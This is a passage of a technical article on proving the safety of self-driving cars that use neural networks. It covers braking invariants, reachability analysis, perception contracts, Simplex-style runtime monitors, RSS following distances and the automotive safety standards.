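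Engineers can sometimes reuse the old proof. If they prove that the new network's output never differs from the old one's by more than 0.1 for the inputs in the specification, the limit of 0.6 still holds, because the old output was at most 0.5. The same kind of calculation gives the limit on quantisation error. This method is less useful when developers retrain the network to change its behaviour, as after a recall. They then need a new proof, which can take days of computing even for small classifiers like Kaulen's.

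An update to the runtime, compiler or accelerator driver can change the network's output even if the weights stay the same. A proof about the ideal function remains valid, but engineers must recheck that the allowance for rounding covers the new program. An allowance that holds for any order of addition would still apply after an update that only reorders sums, but a proof tied to one order would not.

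## Proving that the whole car stays safe

A car can crash even if its network measures every distance correctly. If the network correctly places an obstacle 20 metres ahead but the car needs 25 metres to stop, the software should have braked earlier. A network can also make a harmless error, such as missing a distant pedestrian in one frame and detecting them in the next. Whether an output is safe depends on the car's speed and position, which result from the software's earlier actions.

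A car and its software form a closed loop, because each action changes what the sensors record next. To prove something about the loop, engineers combine the controller, the program that chooses the acceleration and steering, with equations of motion. Two equations are enough for a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. The gap d shrinks at a rate equal to the speed v, and v changes at a rate equal to the acceleration a. The controller picks a new value of a several times a second, and the equations determine how the car moves in between.

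### A condition that braking preserves

The safety requirement is that d never falls below 0. This is hard to prove directly, because a car one metre from the obstacle at 20 metres a second meets the requirement now and violates it a twentieth of a second later. The proof needs a stronger condition, called an invariant, which the car can always maintain once it holds. If the brakes can always slow the car by at least b, a suitable invariant is:

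d ≥ v²/(2b)

The right-hand side is the braking distance. With b = 8 metres per second squared, it is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. While the car brakes at b, the gap shrinks at the rate v. The braking distance also shrinks at the rate 2vb/(2b) = v, so the difference between them stays the same until the car stops.

The controller doesn't have to brake all the time. If it makes a new decision at least every T seconds, it may hold its speed or accelerate as long as the invariant will still hold T seconds later:

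d − (vT + aT²/2) ≥ (v + aT)²/(2b)

Suppose v is 20, T is 0.1 and the proposed acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The car would travel 2.01 metres before the next decision and would then need 25.5 metres to stop, so the controller may accelerate only if the gap is at least 27.51 metres. It may keep its current speed if the gap is at least 27 metres, and below that it must brake.

To complete the proof, engineers show that the invariant holds at the start, that every permitted decision preserves it, and that it implies d ≥ 0. The invariant then holds after any number of decisions, so the proof covers a trip of any length. The proof also covers every controller that makes only permitted decisions, much as seL4's proofs apply to any code that does only what the specification allows. Researchers call the set of permitted decisions a control envelope.

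### Computing where the car could be

Finding an invariant for a complicated system can be difficult. Reachability analysis avoids this step. It starts from a set of possible states and calculates, step by step, every state the car could reach. The table shows this calculation for a car that starts 30 to 31 metres from the obstacle and brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

| Time | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
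|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19 to 20 | 30 to 31 |
| 0.5 s | 15 to 16 | 21 to 22.5 |
| 1 s | 11 to 12 | 14 to 16 |
| 1.5 s | 7 to 8 | 9 to 11.5 |
| 2 s | 3 to 4 | 6 to 9 |
| stopped | 0 | 5 to 8.4 |

The car stops at least 5 metres short from every starting state in the set.

If a neural network chooses the braking, the tool must first compute bounds on the network's output for the whole set, for example by bound propagation. Suppose the network brakes at 8 when the gap is 21 metres and at 6 when it is 22.5. A tool that stores only the range of each quantity must also allow for a car that brakes at 6 when the gap is 21 metres, which never happens. This looseness compounds, as it does over the repeated steps of Alpamayo's action expert, so reachability results usually cover a limited time.

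*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool Verisig has verified simulated race cars in which a neural network steers directly from lidar readings. Nobody has scaled Verisig up to the convolutional networks that usually process camera images. Abdelrahman Sayed Sayed, a doctoral researcher interviewed in AIhub's *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026), is developing faster reachability methods. His tool splits the starting set into smaller regions, so even if it runs out of time, the operator knows which regions it has proved safe and can avoid the rest. It currently runs before the vehicle sets off, but Sayed hopes to run it during operation eventually.

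### A highway proof with no time limit

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses an invariant to prove that a car on a single straight lane never hits another car, however long the trip lasts. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It checks the main proof, which covers one car following another, in about 15 seconds.

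The other car is moving, so the invariant compares two braking distances. Let v be the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car in front. The following car can always brake at b or harder, and the front car never brakes harder than B. The gap between the bumpers must satisfy:

gap > v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If both cars travel at 30 metres a second, with b = 5 and B = 8, the gap must be more than 90 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres, plus an allowance for the reaction time. If the car in front is stationary, w is 0 and the formula is almost the same as the one for an obstacle.

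The proof makes no attempt to predict the other driver, who may choose any acceleration within the car's physical limits at any moment. Braking force and reaction time may also vary during the trip, within fixed bounds. But the proof relies on several assumptions:

- The controller knows the exact positions and speeds of both cars and runs at least every T seconds.
- The brakes always deliver at least b, even on a wet road.
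- The front car never slows down faster than B, as it would if it hit a lorry.
- Neither car exceeds a common speed limit, and nobody changes lanes.
- The trip does not begin in a state where a crash is already unavoidable.

Prebet and colleagues also proved the case where the other car is behind. The controller then avoids a collision by accelerating, which wouldn't always be possible with a third car in front.

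### Checking a network against the envelope

The proof covers a neural network only if the network stays within the control envelope. Prebet and colleagues derived a formula from the envelope that relates the controller's inputs to its permitted outputs. A verifier then has to show:

if the inputs satisfy the invariant, the network's choice satisfies the formula

This is a property of a single decision, like the properties in the neural-network competition, but a proof of it would guarantee safety for unlimited time. The formula contains squared speeds, which most verifiers don't support, so the researchers used their own tool, NCubeV. Their networks receive the positions and speeds of up to five cars instead of an image, and output a decision to brake, hold speed or accelerate.

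Both networks the researchers trained failed. NCubeV divided the unsafe inputs into regions, and the researchers started one simulation from each. They also ran 1,000 ordinary test drives per network, each starting from a state that satisfied the invariant.

| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with an unsafe choice | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Computing time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
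| Crashes from these regions, ordinary front car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 test drives, front car braking hard | 996 | 0 |

The first network was rarely exposed to hard braking in training because the simulator's front cars seldom brake hard. For the second, the researchers made cars brake suddenly far more often and assumed that the following car always had full braking power. This network passed all 1,000 tests, yet the verifier found thousands of situations in which it made an unsafe choice. The simulations behind the crash counts in the middle rows each began where the network was known to make a mistake, so the counts don't measure how often it would crash in normal driving. They do show that a network can pass 1,000 simulated drives and still be dangerous in many situations.

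Prebet and colleagues therefore proved that the envelope is safe. They didn't prove either network safe, although both were tiny compared with a car's perception network; the retrained one had two layers of 16 neurons.

The simulator also differed from the equations in the proof. In its default setting, the command "brake" only lowered a target speed, so a car at speed 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. The researchers had to switch to another setting. Later, the car crashed in 221 simulations despite making an emergency stop, an outcome the proof had ruled out. The simulator had calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. These mismatches arose with just two cars on a straight road, so a carmaker can't assume that a proof's equations match a real car.

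### When a camera measures the gap

The highway controller knows the exact gap, but a car with a camera only has its network's estimate. A verifier can't prove that the estimate is close to the true gap, because the true gap is not one of the network's inputs. Researchers therefore assume a limit on the error, the perception contract mentioned earlier, and prove that the car is safe with any perception system that keeps to it. Mitra and colleagues divide the work into two steps:

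1. Conformance: show from data that the network keeps to the contract.
2. Correctness: prove that the controller and the equations of motion are safe under the contract.

In the braking example, the controller could accelerate if the gap was at least 27.51 metres. If the contract states that the network never overestimates the gap by more than 5 metres, the controller must wait for an estimate of at least 32.51 metres. But a network usually makes larger errors at larger distances. Suppose this one never overestimates the gap by more than 5%, and its worst error at 100 metres is 5 metres. A contract that states the percentage limit lets the car accelerate at an estimate of 28.89 metres (27.51 × 1.05). The second contract describes the same network more precisely, so the car can drive less cautiously with the same guarantee.

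A contract can also help define the operational design domain. Researchers begin with a wide range of conditions, build a contract for them and try to prove the system safe. If the proof fails, they narrow the range and try again. Mitra and colleagues describe a study that used this method to find the light levels and sun angles at which a camera-based system could land an aircraft safely. Other researchers have applied contracts to lane keeping in simulated cars and farm robots.

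The correctness step can be proved rigorously. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that researchers validate conformance with measurements because the perception system and its dependence on the environment are too complex to analyse. In the highway example, the proof could be valid and the car could still crash because the camera network overestimated the gap by more than anyone had observed.

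Some researchers model the camera instead of measuring its errors. One group that Mitra and colleagues cite described a synthetic road scene made of triangles and calculated exactly which image a simple camera would record from each position. The analysis took about an hour for a scene with 800 triangle edges. A real street has far more detail, as well as weather and reflections. The group later made the method much faster by analysing sets of similar images together.

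### From a sample to a probability

A finite set of images can't establish the largest error a network will ever make. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises an earlier approximation of a vision system because it had no formal limit on how often the real errors would fall outside it. Conformal prediction can supply such a limit. For example, if an engineer measures the network's error on 999 labelled images and takes the 990th smallest as the bound, the error on a new image from the same source will stay within that bound with a probability of at least 990/1000, or 99%.

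Even 1% of frames is too many to ignore, as with the bends that the characterizer missed, so the controller has to tolerate some errors outside the bound. In one study that Mitra and colleagues describe, conformal prediction guaranteed 75% safety for a simulated race car with noisy lidar, which is far below what a carmaker would need.

Other methods calculate the probability that a whole trip is safe. Researchers count how often the network gives each answer in each true state, for example how often it reports "clear road" when a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. They combine these frequencies with the controller and the equations of motion. A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of every sequence of events that leads to a collision.

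The frequencies are estimates. If the network misses a pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 images, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* has the model checker use the worst value in that range. With data from a new environment, the method then estimates the probability that the new error rates fall within the old ranges. A result might be that, with 90% confidence, at least 99% of trips in the new city are safe. If the new city has unfamiliar road signs, the 90% confidence should fall, which warns developers that the old proof may not apply. So far, the method has been tested on a synthetic navigation task and on a toy problem in which a car has to climb a hill.

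Many of these models also treat perception errors in successive frames as independent. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and a collision requires five misses in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of five misses would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if 10% of pedestrians carry mattresses, and the network misses them in every frame and always detects everyone else, the probability is one in 10, and the model has underestimated the danger by a factor of 10,000. Mitra and colleagues leave models that take successive frames into account to future work. They also warn that guarantees based on such data hold only within a narrow operational design domain.

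### The dispute over world models

Whether anyone can describe the world well enough for a proof is now part of a wider debate in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI provide a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in the model. Closed-loop proofs about cars already have this structure. Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply to a critic that the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on proving that failures are impossible.

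Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't replace a world model because tests rely on assumptions too. A million safe miles are evidence about the next million only if conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to sharing the road with them. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much assurance they could give. Trained simulators that nobody can inspect rank near the bottom, and these seem to include the networks that generate road images for some vision proofs. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher.

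Critics object that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, lists several versions of this objection. Critics doubt that anyone can measure the starting state of a physical system completely enough, and they expect guarantees to last only for short periods. The essay replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that gives only an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature.

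The highway proof supports this reply. It requires four numbers about the two cars rather than a complete description of the road. It covers anything the other driver might do within the limits of their car, which is how Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour. It also holds for an unlimited time, contrary to what the critics expect.

However, time matters again if the model can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the probability of the model being wrong is at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability that the property holds for an hour is only 96.5%. To limit the risk to one in a million per hour, ε would have to be about one in 36 billion, and no realistic amount of testing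 could confirm that directly.

A sound model can also be too cautious to be useful. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from the car's path and could step out at any moment at 2 metres a second, reaching the path in half a second. To be safe whatever the pedestrian does, the car must be able to stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in that half second. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared:

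0.1v + v²/16 ≤ 0.5v

This limits the car to 6.4 metres a second, or about 14 mph, whenever it passes someone on the pavement. A carmaker that wants to drive faster has to assume that people usually don't step out, and a pedestrian who steps off the kerb violates that assumption. Physical limits on braking are enough for a useful proof on the highway, but a proof for city streets also needs assumptions about behaviour, and the critics have the better case there.

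The same disagreement came up in an online exchange about cars. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* proposes starting from a verified kernel, adding measured failure rates for the sensors, and requiring the car to follow a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced those rules. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich replied that safety in an open world can't be proved, because the car would need an exact measure of its uncertainty about things it has never encountered. He mentioned toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport. The essay's author accepted this as a general claim and added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title at Dietterich's suggestion, but defended a narrower goal, a car that doesn't cause accidents as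 long as the stated assumptions hold.

The narrower goal is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the perception problem. Engineers can measure how often a lidar unit breaks down and add a second one as a backup, but a second perception network may fail on the same inputs as the first.

Advocates also propose monitoring the car for signs that the model is wrong. This is useful even with a proof, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that a car can sometimes check. If the brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared where the proof assumed 8, the car can measure the difference the first time it brakes hard, and drive more slowly from then on. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who also called the hope for useful sound models "risible", was therefore mistaken to argue that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But monitoring can't catch every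 error, because the car can't compare its list of objects with the true list. If every sensor program misses the pedestrian with the mattress, the car's measurements match the model of an empty road until the collision.

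## Placing a verified monitor around an unverified driver

Prebet and colleagues found thousands of situations in which their highway-driving networks chose an unsafe action. A car can stay safe despite such choices if a second program, called a runtime monitor, checks each decision before it reaches the brakes and motor. The monitor can be far simpler than the network because it only has to test whether the car could still reach safety after the proposed action, not find a good action itself.

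### The Simplex design

Most monitors of this kind follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper summarised by Crenshaw (2008). A learned driver, which may be one network or a stack of them, proposes an action, and the monitor tests it. If the action fails the test, a simpler fallback controller takes over, which might only brake. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and an older one based on the 747's.

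The switching condition uses two sets of states, where a state x consists of the positions and speeds that matter:

- R contains states from which the fallback can keep the car safe.
- N(x, u) contains every state the car could pass through before the monitor's next decision if it carries out action u in state x.

The rule is then:

apply u if N(x, u) ⊆ R, otherwise apply the fallback's action

Engineers must prove that no state in R is a collision and that the fallback never takes the car out of R. If both hold, a car that starts in R stays there whatever the learned driver proposes, so R is an invariant, like the braking condition described earlier.

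The monitor has to check where the car is going as well as where it is. In the earlier braking example, a car that needs 25 metres to stop is still in R when it is 25.5 metres from the obstacle. If the learned driver then accelerates for even a tenth of a second, the fallback can no longer stop the car in time.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a pendulum that a neural network balances upright. Their monitor calculates an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of R. When a push drove the index too high, the fallback took over, and the network regained control only once the index had fallen below 0.1. This lower threshold was needed because, with a single threshold, the two controllers could alternate rapidly near the edge. The researchers admit that their monitor should have predicted the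 next state, which they left out to save computing time. The pendulum still never fell, because the true recoverable region was much larger than the R they had calculated.

When R is small, the fallback intervenes when it doesn't need to. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these unnecessary interventions for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They prepare several fallbacks and construct R for the current situation, so the robot can use whichever fallback suits that situation best.

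### A safe following distance

In traffic, R also depends on what other drivers do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of driving rules mentioned earlier, specifies how large a gap a car must keep behind another:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, d is 0. The speeds of the rear and front cars are vᵣ and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max while the rear car is still accelerating at a. The rear car then brakes at b_min, which may be much gentler.

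Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres a second (56 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared:

- distance during the response: 25 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 12.75 m
- rear car's braking distance: 26² / 8 = 84.5 m
- front car's braking distance: 25² / 16 = 39.1 m
- required gap: 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58.2 m

Comparing the total distances is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the rear car is faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

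When the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over these episodes that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a machine-checked proof of the rule in KeYmaera X.

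The rule suits a small monitor because the monitor can check each surrounding car separately and apply the strictest limit on acceleration. However, the result depends heavily on the numbers that engineers put in:

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| none | 58.2 m |
| own car takes 0.8 s to respond | 70.0 m |
| front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 66.0 m |
| front car can stop instantly | 97.3 m |
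| own car always brakes at 8 m/s² or harder | 15.9 m |

### A wrong distance and a missing object

The monitor can allow for a limited sensing error in the same way as the perception contracts described earlier. If the sensors may overstate the gap by up to 3 metres, the monitor requires a measured gap of 61.2 metres instead of 58.2. The required gap rises by about as much, to 61.3 metres, if the front car is travelling at 24 metres a second when the sensors measure 25. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates margins that vary with the vehicle's state, as the percentage limit in the earlier contract does.

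No margin helps if the front car never appears in the monitor's input. The monitor has no gap to compare with d, so it approves acceleration just as it would on an empty road. If a stationary car appears in the input late, at 60 metres, the monitor triggers fallback braking, but in the worst case the self-driving car still hits it at about 17 metres a second.

A monitor that gets its list of objects from the learned driver's own perception network would therefore not protect the pedestrian carrying a mattress. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the monitor a separate detector that groups lidar points by hand-written geometric rules. It detects that something is there without classifying it, so the mattress doesn't stop it from detecting the pedestrian.

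The detector comes with a proven limit, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) restate in *Synergistic Simplex*. It always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With the invented values k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the detector finds any obstacle at least 0.6 metres tall within 50 metres. A car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from 18.1 metres a second, or about 40 mph. To guarantee the same for obstacles 0.3 metres tall, which the detector is only sure to find within 20 metres, the car would have to stay below 24 mph.

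This improves on proofs about the perception network because it covers objects missing from the training data. But it assumes that the lidar and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem. If a pedestrian carrying a mattress steps off the kerb, the monitor would probably order the car to brake, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the car would stop in time.

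### Conformal shielding

Some objects, such as lane markings, have no height for a lidar to measure, so a monitor may have to use a camera network. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* shows how a monitor can allow for the network's errors. A shield is a monitor that restricts the learned driver to permitted actions. Here, the network outputs a set of possible states instead of one estimate, and conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set.

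For example, suppose a vehicle may go straight or right when it is left of the centre line, and in any direction when it is on the line. If the network can't distinguish these two positions, the shield permits only straight and right, the actions allowed in both. If the vehicle might also be at the far right, where the only acceptable action is left, the shield permits no action and the vehicle is stuck.

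The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The camera network had to distinguish 15 combinations of position and heading. The researchers used 15% of their 5,500 images to calibrate the sets. They then used a model checker to calculate the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of getting stuck in runs of up to 30 steps.

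The conformal shield generally made failures less likely than a shield that assumed perfect perception. With 95% prediction sets, the vehicle was also more likely to complete its run. With the stricter statistical guarantees of 99% and 99.5% sets, it was so likely to get stuck that it had a lower chance of completing the run than with the simpler shield.

The 95% guarantee applies to each image, and only if the images resemble those used for calibration. The researchers took the calibration images from random positions, but a shielded vehicle visits some positions more often than others. They therefore do not prove that the permitted actions are safe when perception is imperfect, and leave that to future work. The errors could also be concentrated in one kind of scene, as in the earlier example of pedestrians with mattresses.

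They did prove a limit for perfect perception. If every permitted action leaves a risk of at most λ, and the vehicle never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The strictest shield tested used λ = 0.1. Over 30 steps, this gives a limit of 96%, which is almost no guarantee. Those 30 steps last only three seconds in a car that makes ten decisions a second. Lowering the limit to 1% over the same period would require a λ of about 0.0003.

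### False alarms

A stuck robot on an empty taxiway can wait, but a car that stops for no reason may cause an accident. Suppose a monitor makes ten decisions a second and raises a false alarm once in a million decisions. Each car would stop needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day would make about 1,700 needless stops a day.

Engineers can make the monitor wait for a second reading before it reacts. If this adds a tenth of a second to the response time, the required gap in the RSS example rises from 58.2 to 62.1 metres. Waiting removes false alarms that last for one reading, such as those caused by a stray reflection, but not those that persist.

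Perception Simplex causes many unnecessary stops for a different reason. It treats an obstacle anywhere in view as if it were in the car's own lane, so a van parked beside the road can trigger a full stop. Bansal and colleagues' newer design, Synergistic Simplex, uses the learned driver's lane detection to divide the view into three zones. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles anywhere else.

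Letting the monitor use the driver's lane detection breaks the usual rule that a monitor must not use the outputs of the component it checks. Bansal and colleagues show that some of these outputs are riskier to use than others. Their design forbids the monitor from using any processing step that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault there could make both miss an obstacle. It permits lane detection because the learned obstacle detector doesn't depend on it. As long as lane detection is correct, the monitor still catches every obstacle it would have caught without it.

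If both the lane and obstacle detectors fail, the monitor gives less protection than before. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.5, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.8, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. (These figures are invented.) When both errors occur, the probability of an accident is:

- without a monitor: 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9
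- with Perception Simplex: 0.5
- with lane detection added to the monitor: 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

Bansal and colleagues are too generous to lane detection when they compare relying on it to relying on the brakes. They reason that a car that can't find its lane is unsafe anyway, but both detectors in their experiment belong to one trained model that reads the same sensors, so low sun or an unfamiliar road layout could cause both errors at once. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes at construction sites, which suggests that even an experienced developer can't assume lane information is correct.

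Their design has a second way to avoid needless stops. When an action fails the test, the monitor first sends the violated constraint to the learned driver and requests another action. The fallback takes over only if the new action also fails. This requires a planner that accepts constraints as input, so it doesn't work for the end-to-end network in their main experiment.

### When braking is the wrong fallback

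Even a justified stop can be dangerous. Suppose the car travels at 25 metres a second and another car follows 30 metres behind at the same speed. The other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the fallback brakes at 8, the rear car is still travelling at almost 16 metres a second when it hits the car in front. If the fallback brakes at 4, the gap never falls below 16 metres.

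Gentle braking protects the car behind, but it requires more room ahead. In the RSS example, a car that always brakes at 8 m/s² needs a gap of 15.9 metres, compared with 58.2 metres for one that may brake at 4 m/s². RSS permits the harder braking because under its rules the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance. That may settle who was at fault in a rear-end collision, but passengers can still be hurt in one.

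A better fallback might pull over to the hard shoulder, but proving such a controller safe in advance is difficult. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the need for that proof. An unverified planner supplies a complete escape manoeuvre with each proposed action. The monitor checks the manoeuvre and stores it, and if the next proposal fails, the car carries out the last manoeuvre that passed. This makes the monitor more complicated, because it must also check the lanes in between before approving a move to the shoulder.

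### Drivers who break the assumptions

The RSS proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than b_max, assumed here to be 8 metres per second squared. If it brakes at 10, a car 58.2 metres behind could hit it at about 8 metres a second, or 18 mph. If engineers assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the required gap would be 97.3 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set values such as b_max, because each one is a judgement about what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

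Other drivers will also move into a gap of 58 metres. If one cuts in 20 metres ahead, the gap is immediately too small, and the monitor makes the car fall back. No collision follows unless the new driver brakes hard, but in dense traffic the car may have to fall back again and again. RSS has a rule against cutting in recklessly, but the monitor can't enforce it on other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise only that the car will not cause an accident. They point out that a car closely surrounded by others cannot avoid every collision.

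A monitor also checks only the properties that engineers gave it. A rule about following distance would not have kept the Waymo car out of the flood water. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that monitors for driving mostly check for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. It proposes that they also check whether a command keeps the car out of restricted regions and still lets it complete its trip.

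### Monitors in current vehicles

The developers' own documents describe several related designs, including openpilot's. Its steering limits and separate microcontroller act as a monitor, but they check the command and not the traffic. They would pass a command to keep driving towards a pedestrian, so the human driver must be the fallback.

Waymo's "AI-based" layer for checking trajectories is closer to Simplex. Waymo had described this layer before its cars entered closed lanes in April and May 2026, so the layer probably checked and approved the trajectories that led them there.

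NVIDIA's "classical safety stack" may also be a monitor of this kind. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026) describes Halos, a broader safety system of hardware, software, tools and models. These descriptions are too general to establish a Simplex guarantee. An outsider would need to know the switching condition, the set R, and what the developers have proved about the fallback.

### What the monitor needs from the platform

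The monitor's proof depends on nothing interfering with the monitor, which the platform must ensure. For example, the monitor stores the value b_max = 8. If a faulty program overwrites it with 4, the required gap in the RSS example falls from 58.2 to 19.1 metres, and the monitor approves actions that could lead to a crash. The monitor, the fallback and any stored escape manoeuvre therefore need memory that the learned driver can't write to.

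They also need guaranteed processor time. The response time ρ must cover everything from the lidar measurement to the moment the brakes engage. If another program delays the monitor by 300 milliseconds, ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds and the car needs almost 12 metres more than the monitor calculated. seL4's time budgets can prevent such delays on the processor.

The learned driver can be late too, and the monitor must treat a missing proposal like an unsafe one. In the pendulum experiment, the network ran on Linux and had 4 milliseconds to produce each output. The slowest of 10,000 outputs took 3.98 milliseconds. Because the margin was so small, the monitor checked for a fresh output every time.

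The monitor's sensor data must reach it without passing through the learned driver's software. If that software filters noise from the lidar points before passing them on, a filtering mistake can delete the pedestrian from both lists. The learned driver may receive a copy of the data but must not be able to change the original.

Finally, the monitor must be the only program or device that can send commands to the brakes, steering or motor. In the Jeep attack, the intruders sent messages from a chip that had its own connection to the CAN bus, so the messages would have bypassed a monitor on the main computer. Engineers can use capabilities to give only the monitor access to the bus driver, but they must also remove or filter every other physical connection to the bus. The monitor must also be able to brake by itself if the main computer crashes, which openpilot's microcontroller can't do.

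Nesti and colleagues built most of this for a small rover. A hypervisor divided the rover's computer into two virtual machines. One ran the neural network and had the camera and the internet connection. The other ran the monitor and fallback on its own processor cores and memory, and had the lidar and the only connection to the motors. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle.

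They then simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network requested. The monitor reduced the speed whenever the rover came too close to a wall, and the rover finished the course. But the test also exposed a weakness in the monitor's design, because a monitor shouldn't rely on a property of the component it guards against. To avoid false alarms in a corridor two metres wide, the researchers had made the safety zones at the sides small. They justified this by noting that the network could never request more than 1 metre a second, but the attack removed that limit.

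The rover's monitor also ran on Linux with ROS 2, partly because the lidar and motor software was available for them. All of that code is part of the monitor's trusted computing base. A carmaker could run the monitor directly on seL4 instead, but would need small, trustworthy drivers for the lidar and the CAN bus.

The accelerator, its device driver and the inference runtime no longer have to be trusted for the properties the monitor enforces. If any of them corrupts the network's output, the monitor can reject the result like any other bad proposal. This makes a verified kernel much more valuable to a car with a learned driver, because the part that needs protection is small enough to verify. The monitor could run on the small second computer suggested earlier for the braking limiter, although that computer would have to be fast enough to process hundreds of thousands of lidar points a second.

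## Combining proofs, tests and road miles in a safety case

A proof about a runtime monitor assumes that the brakes are strong enough, that the lidar works and that no other device can command the motor. A carmaker has to justify these assumptions with other kinds of evidence before it puts the car on the road. It brings the evidence together in a document called a safety case. The safety case states a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these roads", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each.

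### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, and the standard lists suitable methods for each level. For software at levels C and D, it recommends formal verification, but less strongly than testing against written requirements. Both methods need a written requirement, which is hard to write for a pedestrian detector.

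ISO 21448 covers cars that work as built but misjudge the scene. Developers have to search for conditions that trigger misjudgements, such as low sun, and reduce the risk from those they find. They must also show that the risk is acceptably small from conditions they haven't found, such as a pedestrian carrying a mattress if nobody has thought to test for one.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers AI components. It requires developers to derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, control the quality and coverage of the training data, and keep checking the component after release. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and an independent assessment of that case. It lists the topics the case must address but leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer.

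None of the four standards requires formal proof of a learned component. Requiring one would be premature, because no verifier can yet prove that a full-size driving network is robust even to small pixel changes. Suppliers do use the standards, however. For example, NVIDIA runs an accredited laboratory that inspects its partners' products against the three ISO standards.

### What regulators require

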